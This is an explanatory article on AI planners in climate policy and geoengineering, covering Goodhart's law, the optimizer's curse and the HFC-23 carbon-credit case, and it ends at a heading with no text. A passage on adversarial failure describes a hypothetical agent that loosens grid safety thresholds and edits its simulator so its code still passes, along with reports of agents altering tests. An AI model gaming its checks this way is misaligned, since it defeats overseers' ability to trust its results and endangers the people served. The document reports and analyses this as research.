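# AI optimizers in climate policy, carbon markets and solar geoengineering: the risk of narrow objectives

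## Background: climate decisions as optimization problems

Governments, companies and researchers often treat climate decisions as optimization problems. They choose a number to represent success, such as tons of carbon dioxide cut per dollar, and look for the course of action that maximizes or minimizes it. Some researchers now give part of that search to AI systems, which can try far more options than a human analyst. An AI planner is an AI system that searches for, recommends or carries out a course of action to score well on such a number.

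The number being optimized rarely covers everything people want from a climate policy. It is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal, and proxies tend to stop tracking the goal once people optimize for them (Goodhart's law). A narrow objective is one that omits outcomes, people or periods that matter. With or without AI, a thorough search on a narrow objective can produce a plan that scores very well but causes harm that the objective doesn't count.

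### A city with three choices

A hypothetical city has $10 million to spend on climate measures. It can capture methane from its landfill, insulate homes, or replace diesel buses with electric ones, and any one of these could use the whole budget. The city measures its emissions cuts in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that makes different greenhouse gases comparable by multiplying the mass of each by a warming factor.

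| Measure | Tons cut per $1,000 | Value of cleaner air per $1,000 | Total benefit per $1,000, at $50 a ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landfill methane capture | 50 | $100 | $2,600 |
| Home insulation | 20 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Electric buses | 10 | $3,000 | $3,500 |

The decision variables are the quantities the city controls, which here are the sums *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, in thousands of dollars, that it spends on the landfill, the homes and the buses. Constraints are limits that every plan must satisfy. Here the three sums cannot exceed 10,000 in total, and none can be negative. The objective function gives each plan a single score, here 50*x*₁ + 20*x*₂ + 10*x*₃ tons. An optimizer is any procedure that finds the plan with the best score. The table is enough to solve this problem. The best plan spends the whole budget on the landfill, for 500,000 tons.

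Now suppose the city values each ton at $50 and adds the value of cleaner air. The objective function becomes 2,600*x*₁ + 1,500*x*₂ + 3,500*x*₃ dollars, and the best plan spends everything on buses. That plan cuts only 100,000 tons, but its total benefit is $35 million, compared with $26 million for the landfill. The optimizer worked correctly both times, and the change in objective moved buses from last place to first.

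Adding the missing term is not enough, because somebody has to set its weight. If the city valued the buses' cleaner air at $2,000 per $1,000 spent instead of $3,000, the landfill would again rank higher, and the air along the bus routes would be no better than if the city had never counted it. The city could instead protect the neglected outcome with a constraint, keeping tons as its objective but reserving at least $3 million for buses. This would yield 380,000 tons, 120,000 fewer than without the constraint. The city would not have to put a dollar value on health, but someone would still have to justify the $3 million figure.

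### Where these problems arise

Economists use integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate, to compare climate policies. In the optimizing versions, the decision variables are typically how fast to cut emissions and how much to invest in each period. The objective function is a single measure of human welfare, summed over a century or more.

Carbon markets trade carbon credits, each a certificate for one ton of carbon dioxide equivalent that a project is said to have avoided or removed. A buyer who looks for the cheapest credits is solving the city's first problem on a global scale. But nobody can measure an avoided ton directly, because it is the difference between actual emissions and a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project.

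Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, describes two leading methods. Stratospheric aerosol injection would place reflective particles, or gases that form them, high in the atmosphere. Marine cloud brightening would spray sea salt into low ocean clouds. Natural processes remove the particles, so operators would have to keep replacing them, and someone would decide each time how much to release, where and when. *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017) states this as a formal problem and derives the best aerosol schedule with pencil-and-paper mathematics. This is possible because its climate model treats the whole Earth as a single point with one temperature. Such a model cannot represent a region losing its rain, whatever objective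 function is used. GAO lists changes in rain and snowfall among the possible harms, along with air pollution and damage to the ozone layer.

### The kinds of AI involved

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in later runs. The aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that maximizes the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. The reward serves as the objective function. Choosing γ also involves judging how much the future should count. With one step per year, a reward a century away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward today if γ = 0.99, and about 0.6 percent if γ = 0.95. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*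 (2022) applies reinforcement learning to AYS, a small model that combines climate and economy.

Trial and error takes many trials, and full climate models are slow and expensive to run. An emulator is a fast approximation of such a model, usually a neural network trained on the slower model's output or on weather records. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019) proposes training the planner inside an emulator.

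Emulators are weakest where a geoengineering planner would most need them, because it would be searching among conditions that nobody has observed. Gavin (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, a review on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, reports that atmospheric emulators do well on the short forecasts they were built for, but give widely differing and mostly unreliable answers when researchers raise ocean temperatures uniformly. Gavin attributes this to the emulators learning correlations instead of physics. In weather records, tomorrow usually resembles today, so an emulator given a suddenly warmer ocean tends to predict little change when it should predict warming. The emulators in the review do not respond to carbon dioxide at all, and Gavin does not count them as real climate models yet.

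Gradient search uses a differentiable climate model, which calculates both the outcome of a choice and how much that outcome would change if each input changed slightly. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. If *L* is the error to reduce and *a* is an input, the optimizer replaces *a* with *a* − η(∂*L*/∂*a*), where η is a small step size, then runs the model again and repeats. One backward pass through the calculation gives the sensitivity to every input, and the amount of computation barely grows with the number of inputs.

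Chaos in the atmosphere limits how far ahead gradients are reliable. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, compared their gradients with the results of changing each input slightly and rerunning the model. The two agreed well over 7 and 14 days (correlations of 0.91 and 0.87) but poorly over 28 days (0.49). The researchers therefore optimize 8 to 14 days at a time, applying each result before moving on to the next period.

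The newest tools are agents built on large language models. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026) describes them as systems that plan, write and run code, and revise their own results with limited human oversight. At that event, Stephan Hoyer of Periodic Labs said an agent had taken a couple of hours to build a new feature for an atmospheric model, a job he had expected to take a doctoral student about three months. He said agents have improved most on tasks with checkable answers, such as code that must pass a test, and much less on tasks where the measure of success is fuzzy. Most climate policy falls in the second group. Sameer Mohammed of Amazon's cloud division said at the same event that the hard part is no longer writing the code but "defining what you're actually trying to do".

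Agents may also make gradient search far more widely available. Most climate models are written in Fortran, an old programming language with no built-in way to compute gradients. According to Gavin, a team led by Koldunov showed in August 2026 that agents could quickly translate a full ocean model into a differentiable form without compromising the physics.

### What AI does in climate work in late 2026

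AI is already in operational use for prediction. *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a survey of ten specialists for the news site Carbon Brief, quotes the climate scientist William Collins on the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which now officially issues AI forecasts alongside those from its traditional system. Scientists also use AI in measurement, to analyse satellite images. Predicting further ahead is harder because there are no observations of the future climate for a system to learn from. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office told Tandon that the promising approach is to use AI to speed up physics-based models.

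Geoengineering research also uses AI for prediction. Full simulations of aerosol injection take a lot of computing power. *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations* (2026) uses a type of neural network best known for generating images to add the fine rainfall detail that coarse simulations lack.

AI also helps researchers review the climate literature. A team led by Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini model to help review 79 papers on the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that could collapse. The Star's *AI ‘scientists’ help human ones answer urgent climate questions* (2026) reports that the work took 46 person-hours, roughly a tenth of the usual time. Gemini wrote 42 percent of the final text under substantial human oversight.

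There are more plans to use AI to recommend or take climate decisions than examples of its use. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) lists the modelling of policy interventions among five areas where AI could help the climate transition. The National Academies' *Accelerating Climate Progress with AI* summarizes a January 2026 workshop on where AI might support climate decisions. A case from the Columbia event shows what that support can look like at present. The agent only predicted that a neighbourhood was prone to coming heat waves, and a resident used its analysis to campaign successfully for sprinkler caps on the neighbourhood's fire hydrants.

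Electricity grids are a natural place for an AI system to make decisions itself, because supply must match demand at every moment and operators solve hard optimization problems to set each power station's output. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019) reported that some operators had begun to pilot automated balancing methods on small test cases. The report is seven years old, so it is limited evidence about grids today. It also describes a neural network that combines prediction with decision-making, because its demand forecasts are designed to minimize scheduling costs instead of maximizing accuracy. Anyone who relies on those forecasts is also accepting the objective that someone chose for them.

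AI-designed cooling strategies and the policies that reinforcement learning finds in AYS exist only in simulation. Dubey and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of an algorithm, and their model leaves out aerosol behaviour, ocean adjustment and practical limits on deployment.

Almost certainly no AI system controls a real geoengineering deployment, mainly because there is so little to control. GAO judges the technology for large-scale release immature and counts only a few outdoor experiments. One company, Make Sunsets, has been launching balloons of sulfur dioxide since 2022. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company reports 213 balloons so far. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* puts the total release that the company disclosed to US regulators at about 0.1 tons. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo, the standard natural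 comparison, put millions of tons of material into the atmosphere.

A better-funded company, Stardust, is developing its own particles. SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in a tracker of outdoor experiments, records low-altitude tests that the company describes as equipment checks. It lists no current plans for outdoor trials. Neither GAO nor SRM360 mentions an AI system choosing when, where or how much to release. This is only weak evidence that no such system is used, but balloon releases on this scale would hardly need one.

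For a large deployment, however, Reflective's *Observational requirements for the stratosphere*, part of a research roadmap, argues that responsible injection needs a feedback loop: monitor the stratosphere, compare the measurements with the predictions, and adjust the injections if the two diverge. An AI planner could in principle run this loop, but researchers do not yet know how precise or frequent the measurements would have to be. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) at Stardust have proposed safety and controllability requirements for any such system. These requirements also guide the company's own development, but no agreed authority exists to adopt them. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found the field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment when more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 to discuss deliberate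 intervention in the climate.

### Four ways a plan can go wrong

When a climate plan turns out badly, the cause is sometimes, but not always, a narrow objective. In the invented city, the tons-only plan leaves people along the bus routes breathing diesel exhaust even if every figure in the table is true and everyone involved is honest. Fixing that plan requires changing the objective or adding a constraint.

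Gaming is done by the people whose performance the number measures. Suppose the city pays the landfill's operator for each ton of methane captured. The operator stops sending food waste to be composted and buries it instead, which produces more methane to capture. The meters are accurate and the operator has broken no rule, but the payments now reward creating the gas. The city would have to change what it pays for or forbid the practice, since better meters would not help.

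Fraud involves a false record, as when an operator bills for methane that nobody captured. Audits and penalties are the right tools against it, and the objective function may not need to change.

Honest model error is a wrong estimate made in good faith. The engineers predict 50 tons per $1,000. But much of the waste has already decayed, so the true figure is 15. At 15 tons, the landfill is a worse buy than insulation, even by the city's own narrow standard.

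One way to separate these causes is to imagine that every number was correct and everyone behaved as the plan assumed. If the result would still have been bad, the objective was too narrow. Real cases often mix the causes, and optimization makes honest errors worse. An optimizer picks the options with the highest estimated scores, so it tends to pick ones whose scores are overestimated, and this bias can grow as it compares more options. An extreme case is an AI planner that finds a fault in an emulator and bases its strategy on it. This looks like gaming, but it is model error, because no person is responding to a measure and a more accurate model would remove the problem.

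## Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

Simple arithmetic shows how far an optimizer's top-scoring option is likely to fall short of its score. Let *G* be the goal, meaning how good an option really is, and let *M* be the measure the optimizer uses, in the same units, such as tons or dollars. Then *M* = *G* + error, and an option with a positive error looks better than it is.

An objective that leaves out something people care about produces errors even when the instruments are accurate. In the invented city, where a ton is worth $50, buses have a measured benefit of $500 per $1,000 spent under the tons-only objective. Their total benefit is $3,500, so the error is −$3,000. The error for the landfill is only −$100, so the measure ranks the landfill above the buses.

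Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem independently, before Goodhart.

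### What a high score is worth

In the simplest case, *G* and the error are independent and normally distributed, and both average zero across the options. The expected value of an option that scores *m* is then

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(error)).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between options. Suppose the goal has a standard deviation of 1 and the error a standard deviation of 3. The variances are 1 and 9, so the fraction is one tenth, and an option that scores 10 has a goal value of 1 on average. That score is much more likely to come from a goal value of 1 and an error of 9, which is three standard deviations above average, than from a goal value of 10 and no error, because goal values ten standard deviations above average almost never occur.

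The measure is unbiased over all the options, and a higher score still means a higher expected goal value. Moving from a score of 5 to a score of 10 raises the expected goal value from 0.5 to 1. Someone with no other information should therefore still pick the top scorer, but would be wrong to expect the goal value to match its score.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this disappointment results from choosing the option with the highest estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options the average disappointment is about 2, and with 10,000 it is about 3.9.

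The same thing happens to an AI planner with an imperfect climate model. Suppose every strategy it considers would really prevent 0.50°C of warming, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10°C. The best of three strategies will appear to prevent about 0.59°C, the best of 30 about 0.70°C, and the best of 10,000 about 0.89°C. A faster emulator lets the planner compare more strategies, which makes the forecast for the winning strategy less believable. In practice, similar strategies share much of their error, so the forecast for the best of 10,000 close variants would be less exaggerated. An error common to every strategy doesn't affect which one the planner chooses, but it still makes the forecast wrong.

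The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for the three options when their true values are evenly spaced. With gaps of one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22). With gaps of three standard deviations, it is 0.07, and the analyst picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

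Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that shrinks each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand, and shrinks noisier estimates more. This can change the ranking. After shrinking, the untested strategy that scored 10 with an error of standard deviation 3 is worth 1, while a well-studied strategy that scored 4 with an error of standard deviation 1 is worth 2. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates many options together. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies the approach to online experiments and lets the amount of shrinkage vary between them. But any such correction needs a credible figure for how much true values and errors vary, and untried geoengineering strategies have no track record from which to estimate one.

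### Benign, weak and strong forms

So far a higher score has always meant a better option on average. Whether this holds under very strict selection depends on how common extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models optimization as keeping only the top fraction of options by *M*, and examines what happens to *G* as that fraction shrinks.

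The important property of each distribution is its tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution, a value more than six standard deviations above the mean is over a million times less likely than one more than three above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare much more slowly. Under a power law, a common heavy-tailed type, doubling the size of an error might make it eight times less likely, however large the error already is. Ratios such as tons per dollar are prone to heavy tails because a cost estimate mistakenly close to zero produces an enormous score.

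*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines three forms of the law by what happens to the goal as selection on *M* gets stricter. In the benign form, *M* gradually stops distinguishing between the top options, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays below its maximum however strict the selection. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum. The earlier paper used "strong" more loosely, for any case where *M* and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The table uses the 2025 definitions.

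| Goal | Error | Relation between them | Expected goal as selection tightens | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Independent | Keeps rising, and the measure stays informative | None |
| Normal | Normal | Independent | Keeps rising | Benign |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Independent | Rises, then levels off below 1 | Weak |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Independent | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options | Weak ("strong" in 2024) |
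| Exponential | Power law, largest where the goal is low | Dependent | Falls to its minimum | Strong |

The fall in the fourth row is surprising, because the error there is independent of the goal. It happens because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a lot. Suppose an error that must exceed *x* exceeds it by *x*/2 on average, and the threshold for selection is 10. A worthless option (*G* = 0) needs an error of at least 10, so if it passes it scores 15 on average. A perfect option (*G* = 1) needs an error of only 9, so if it passes it scores 14.5 on average. Because the worse options that pass have higher scores on average, raising the threshold favours them. At extreme thresholds, a difference of 1 in the goal hardly affects which options pass, and the selected options are no better than a random draw.

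Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar result for goals with no upper limit. If the proxy's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, strict selection on the proxy leaves the goal's expected value at its ordinary average. If the independent error instead has a sufficiently light tail, the goal's expected value grows without limit as selection becomes stricter.

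The assumption that a measure's errors are independent of the goal matters as much as the assumption that they have light tails, and it is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones. Its errors have light tails and average zero at every level of the goal. Extreme scores still come almost entirely from middling options, because large errors are much more common than exceptional options. However high the threshold, the options that score above it are on average no better than the top of the middling range.

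When the goal and the error are dependent, strict selection can do harm as well as disappoint. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for the expected goal under strict selection replaces the earlier fraction with (var(*G*) + *c*) / (var(*G*) + var(error) + 2*c*), where *c* is the covariance of the goal and the error. They state the result for goals that vary more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. The earlier example doesn't meet that condition, because the goal has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 9. If *c* is −2, so that worse options tend to have higher errors, the fraction becomes −1/6. An option that scores 10 then delivers about −1.7 on average, which is worse than picking at random.

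Heavier tails are not always worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because of the particular way the goal and the error are linked.

Evidence from real AI systems also suggests that a proxy's errors depend on the quality of what it scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the learned scorers that developers use to train language models, and found scores consistent with light tails. If the errors were also independent of quality, heavy optimization should have been safe, but earlier experiments had found that optimizing too hard for such scores makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think dependent errors are the most likely explanation.

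### Four ways for a measure to fail

The tail results describe how badly a measure can fail, but the remedy depends on why it fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure, which often occur together.

Regressional failure is the statistical selection effect worked through above. Suppose a ministry meters the heat loss of 500 public buildings for a week each and renovates the worst ten. Some of the ten are leaky buildings, but others had a window open that week, so the renovations save less than the readings suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as probably the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayesian shrinkage is designed for it.

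In extremal failure, optimization pushes the system outside the range where the measure was valid. A utility might find from its records that each new solar panel has cut emissions by the same amount, so its planner recommends panels on every roof in the region. Once solar power covers all midday demand, another panel does not reduce emissions at noon. The records were accurate, but they came from a grid with less solar power. Here the system behaves differently past a certain point. In other cases the relationship was always curved, but the data covered too narrow a range to show it.

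*Embedded Agency* considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden. Shrinking the estimates by their past errors won't help much, since those errors come from the wrong range. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, which under strong optimization produce answers unlike those used to train the scorer. Superficial signs of quality then dominate the score. The emulators that Gavin reviewed have a similar weakness.

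Causal failure comes from acting on something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, a city might notice that neighbourhoods with more bicycle racks have lower transport emissions, and install racks in its outer suburbs. Emissions don't change, because the original neighbourhoods had both racks and low emissions as a result of having shops and jobs close by.

An action can also alter a relationship that planners understood correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind farm sited using a map of wind speeds, where the turbines then slow the wind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated this kind of feedback with an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what they have already seen. The measure used to score candidate algorithms underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 candidates, its correlation with the goal was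 0.8, but the candidate that scored highest on the measure achieved only 986 on the goal, when 56,539 was attainable.

The fourth variant, adversarial failure, includes gaming of the kind the landfill's operator practised. Suppose a city announces that next year it will pay offices for each unit of electricity they save compared with this year. Some owners might then leave the heating on at weekends until December to raise the baseline. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Adversarial failure can also happen without payment, when people know which measure a regulator will use and adapt to it for their own ends.

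The manipulator could also be an AI system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this variant out because the models of the time were too weak for such strategies. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a highly capable agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. They compare this to recent reports of agents that changed software tests to improve their scores. Editing the simulator goes further than exploiting an existing fault in an emulator, because the agent tampers with the instrument that scores it.

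### When optimizing a proxy is safe

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law can fairly be called a slogan, since people can cite it after any disappointing result and it rarely helps them predict which measures will fail. Taken literally, it would also rule out every target, including ones that work. The mathematical versions are more useful because they give conditions under which optimizing a proxy is safe.

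The loss from choosing the option with the highest *M* has an upper bound that requires no assumptions about distributions. The chosen option's *M* is at least as high as the truly best option's, so the loss cannot exceed the chosen option's error minus the best option's error. If engineers can show that no two options' errors differ by more than 5 tons per $1,000, their choice will be within 5 tons per $1,000 of the best. In the invented city, the errors of the landfill and the buses differ by $2,900, so the bound is too loose to be useful. The actual loss from choosing the landfill is $900.

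Without such a bound, safety depends on several conditions all holding. The measure's error should be independent of the goal and have a light tail, or at least a lighter one than the goal's. The chosen option must stay within the range where people have checked the measure. Actions that change the measure must also change the goal, and nobody who can manipulate the measure should gain by doing so. A meter on a power station's coal supply, read by an independent inspector, comes close to meeting these conditions if the goal is to burn less coal there, but it would be a poor proxy for the health of people nearby.

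Narrow objectives tend not to meet these conditions, because the omitted outcome often competes with the measured one for the same money, land or time. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who found conditions under which every proxy that omits even one valued attribute leads to catastrophe. Maier, Maier and David (2025) explain in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that this happens because the optimizer gives up any amount of the unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in the measured one.

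These results do not mean that every proxy is dangerous. Marklund and colleagues point out that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been benign, and that designers could usually fix the objective. But they also prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective based on outcomes would need an impractical amount of information about human preferences to keep a very capable agent from causing catastrophe. The basic version of the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. That assumption fits many climate outcomes poorly, since a world at 1.8°C of warming is probably about as good as one at 1.81°C. A second version gives similar outcomes a shared value but still treats separate groups as unrelated.

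They also proved a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want is enough to build a proxy that improves matters, as long as the agent optimizes it only to a limited degree.

How strictly one can select before doing harm again depends on the tails of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. If *M* and *G* have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half may be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is far too cautious for normal errors, and it varies widely even among heavy-tailed cases. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only at around the top one in four million. Stopping the search early is a sensible precaution, but no single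 stopping point suits every measure.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because human preferences are too vague to write as a formula, so the error is unknowable. The argument is strongest for the general-purpose AI systems they have in mind. A climate planner's goals are partly physical, and people can later check whether the rain fell or emissions dropped. But a modest sample of past results would reveal little about rare, large errors. If one strategy in a thousand has a huge error, 100 randomly chosen checks will miss all such strategies about 90 percent of the time. A planner that searches 10,000 strategies will find about ten of them and probably rank them near the top.

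*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs to be validated under the same selection pressure it will face in use. For a climate planner, this means checking the optimizer's highest-ranked strategies with a slower model or real measurements, because a proxy that fits ordinary strategies well on average may still be inaccurate for the highest-ranked ones.

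## Weighing one gas against another: HFC-23 and carbon dioxide equivalence

Most climate objectives count tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, so anyone who optimizes one accepts a conversion rate between gases. Each gas's rate is its warming factor, or global warming potential. To calculate it, scientists imagine releasing one ton of the gas and one ton of carbon dioxide at the same time. They add up the extra heat each would trap over the next *H* years, then divide the gas's total by carbon dioxide's.

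A gas's conversion factor depends on the time horizon, *H*. If a gas decays with an average lifetime of τ years, the heat it traps over *H* years is proportional to τ(1 − e^(−*H*/τ)). Methane lasts about 12 years, so this expression rises from 9.7 over 20 years to 12.0 over 100, an increase of less than a quarter. The heat trapped by carbon dioxide grows almost fourfold between the same two horizons, because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. Methane's factor therefore falls from about 81 over 20 years to about 28 over 100, according to the 2021 assessment by the UN's climate science panel, the latest full one.

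HFC-23, an industrial waste gas that lasts more than two centuries, by contrast has a higher factor over a longer horizon. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) gives a factor of 12,000 over 20 years, and *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) gives 14,800 over 100 years. Physics can determine the factor for any horizon, but not which horizon to use. A factor counts every year up to the horizon *H* equally and ignores later years, so choosing *H* is a judgment about how much the future matters, much like choosing γ in reinforcement learning.

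In an objective function, these factors are weights. The score for cutting several gases is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is the tons cut of one gas and each *w* is its warming factor. In the invented city, the landfill's 50 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per $1,000 are about 1.8 tons of methane, counted at the 100-year factor. At the 20-year factor, the same methane counts as about 145 tons. With each ton worth $50, the landfill's total benefit per $1,000 rises from $2,600 to about $7,300, which is more than the buses' $3,500. Changing *H* from 100 years to 20 would therefore lead the city to switch its whole budget to the landfill.

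### What a ton of HFC-23 was worth

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let industrialized countries meet part of their emissions targets with credits from projects in developing countries. By mid-2010 the CDM had approved 2,326 projects and issued about 430 million credits. Szabo's *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* reports that over half of those credits had gone to 19 projects that burned HFC-23.

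HFC-23 forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* (2010) gives a range of 1.4 to 4 tons of HFC-23 per 100 tons of HCFC-22, depending on how a plant operates. Plants in developing countries generally vented this waste into the air, although an incinerator destroys almost all of it.

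The CDM used a warming factor of 11,700 for HFC-23, a 100-year estimate from the 1990s, so a plant earned 11,700 credits for each ton it burned. Whoever bought those credits could then emit 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. If the plant would otherwise have vented the HFC-23, the warming avoided by burning it equals, by that estimate, the warming from the buyer's emissions. If the plant made extra HFC-23 in order to burn it, burning it avoids no warming, and the buyer's 11,700 tons are a net addition to the atmosphere.

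The weight given to HFC-23 was reasonable, and later estimates were higher. But it tied payments to the gas's value in carbon dioxide, which was far above the cost of burning it, and factory managers had some control over how much gas there was to burn.

In September 2004, as UNFCCC (2005), a paper from the UN climate convention, records, the CDM's Executive Board asked for a review of its HFC-23 crediting method. Researchers at Germany's Öko-Institut responded with a short calculation. Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, assumed that a plant makes 4 kg of HFC-23 per 100 kg of HCFC-22, the default ratio at the time. In their most cautious scenario, a credit sells for $3.00 and destruction costs $0.80 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent:

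- Net revenue per credit: $3.00 − $0.80 = $2.20
- Net revenue per kg of HFC-23: $2.20 × 11.7 = $25.74
- Net revenue per kg of HCFC-22: $25.74 × 0.04 = $1.03

A kilogram of HCFC-22 cost about $1.70 to make, and the credits cut that cost by about 60 percent, to $0.67. With credits at $10 and destruction at $0.30, the net revenue was $4.54 per kg, so a plant could have given its refrigerant away and still made a profit. At credit prices above about $4, building a plant just to burn its waste would have been profitable.

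Schneider and colleagues predicted that cheap HCFC-22 would sell in larger quantities and that governments would have a reason not to regulate HFC-23. They thought these side effects would probably outweigh the direct reductions. HCFC-22 also damages the ozone layer and is a greenhouse gas, with one ton equivalent to 1,700 tons of carbon dioxide in their figures. But the Kyoto Protocol didn't cover HCFC-22, so any extra ton that leaked counted as zero in the credit calculation.

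### How the plants responded

The Board tightened the rules before most of the projects registered. A plant could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level in a base period between 2000 and 2004. Its credited ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 could not exceed 3 percent or its lowest annual ratio in that period, whichever was lower. Plants without three years of operation in the base period could not take part, which ruled out building new ones for the credits.

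Many plants then produced right up to the limits. The CDM Methodologies Panel found that twelve stopped making HCFC-22 when they reached the credited amount. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a formal request by the campaign group CDM Watch to change the rules, describes one Chinese plant, project 767. It made 15 to 20 tons a day until it reached its limit, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The request also lists eleven plants that ran at or just above their credited ratio, although most plants' ratios had varied much more before the credits began.

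A low ratio during crediting would have cost a plant money, so the most informative periods are those when a plant could not earn credits. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 in these periods than when they could claim credits. Two plants used up their annual allowance early and went a whole reporting period without credits. One of them, Changshu Haike in China (project 1105), averaged a ratio of 1.1 percent from December 2008 to April 2009, while its HCFC-22 output stayed in the normal range. When credits were available, its ratio was above its limit, which the rules would have set at its 2003 ratio of 1.64 percent. If the plant could have held 1.1 percent all year, it could have avoided generating about a third of the HFC-23 it earned credits for. Quimobásicos, a plant in Mexico, showed the same pattern.

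Comparing a plant with itself removes most differences in equipment and skill, and the numbers come from the plants' own monitoring reports. Still, only two plants allow this comparison, and a ratio can also change with the catalyst's age and how hard the plant is running.

Evidence from Russia makes an innocent explanation less likely. Three large Russian projects earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulfur hexafluoride (SF₆), another powerful greenhouse gas. They earned them under Joint Implementation, a parallel Kyoto scheme for industrialized countries in which the host government could approve projects and issue credits itself. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* (2015) reports that the projects removed the safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised waste gas output to unprecedented levels.

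Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* (2015) describes the underlying research, by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss. At one plant, waste SF₆ rose from 2 percent of useful SF₆ before the plant could earn credits to 16.9 percent afterward. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits, more than half of the 54 million that Yeo reports for the four Russian factories in the study.

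### Did the projects still cut emissions?

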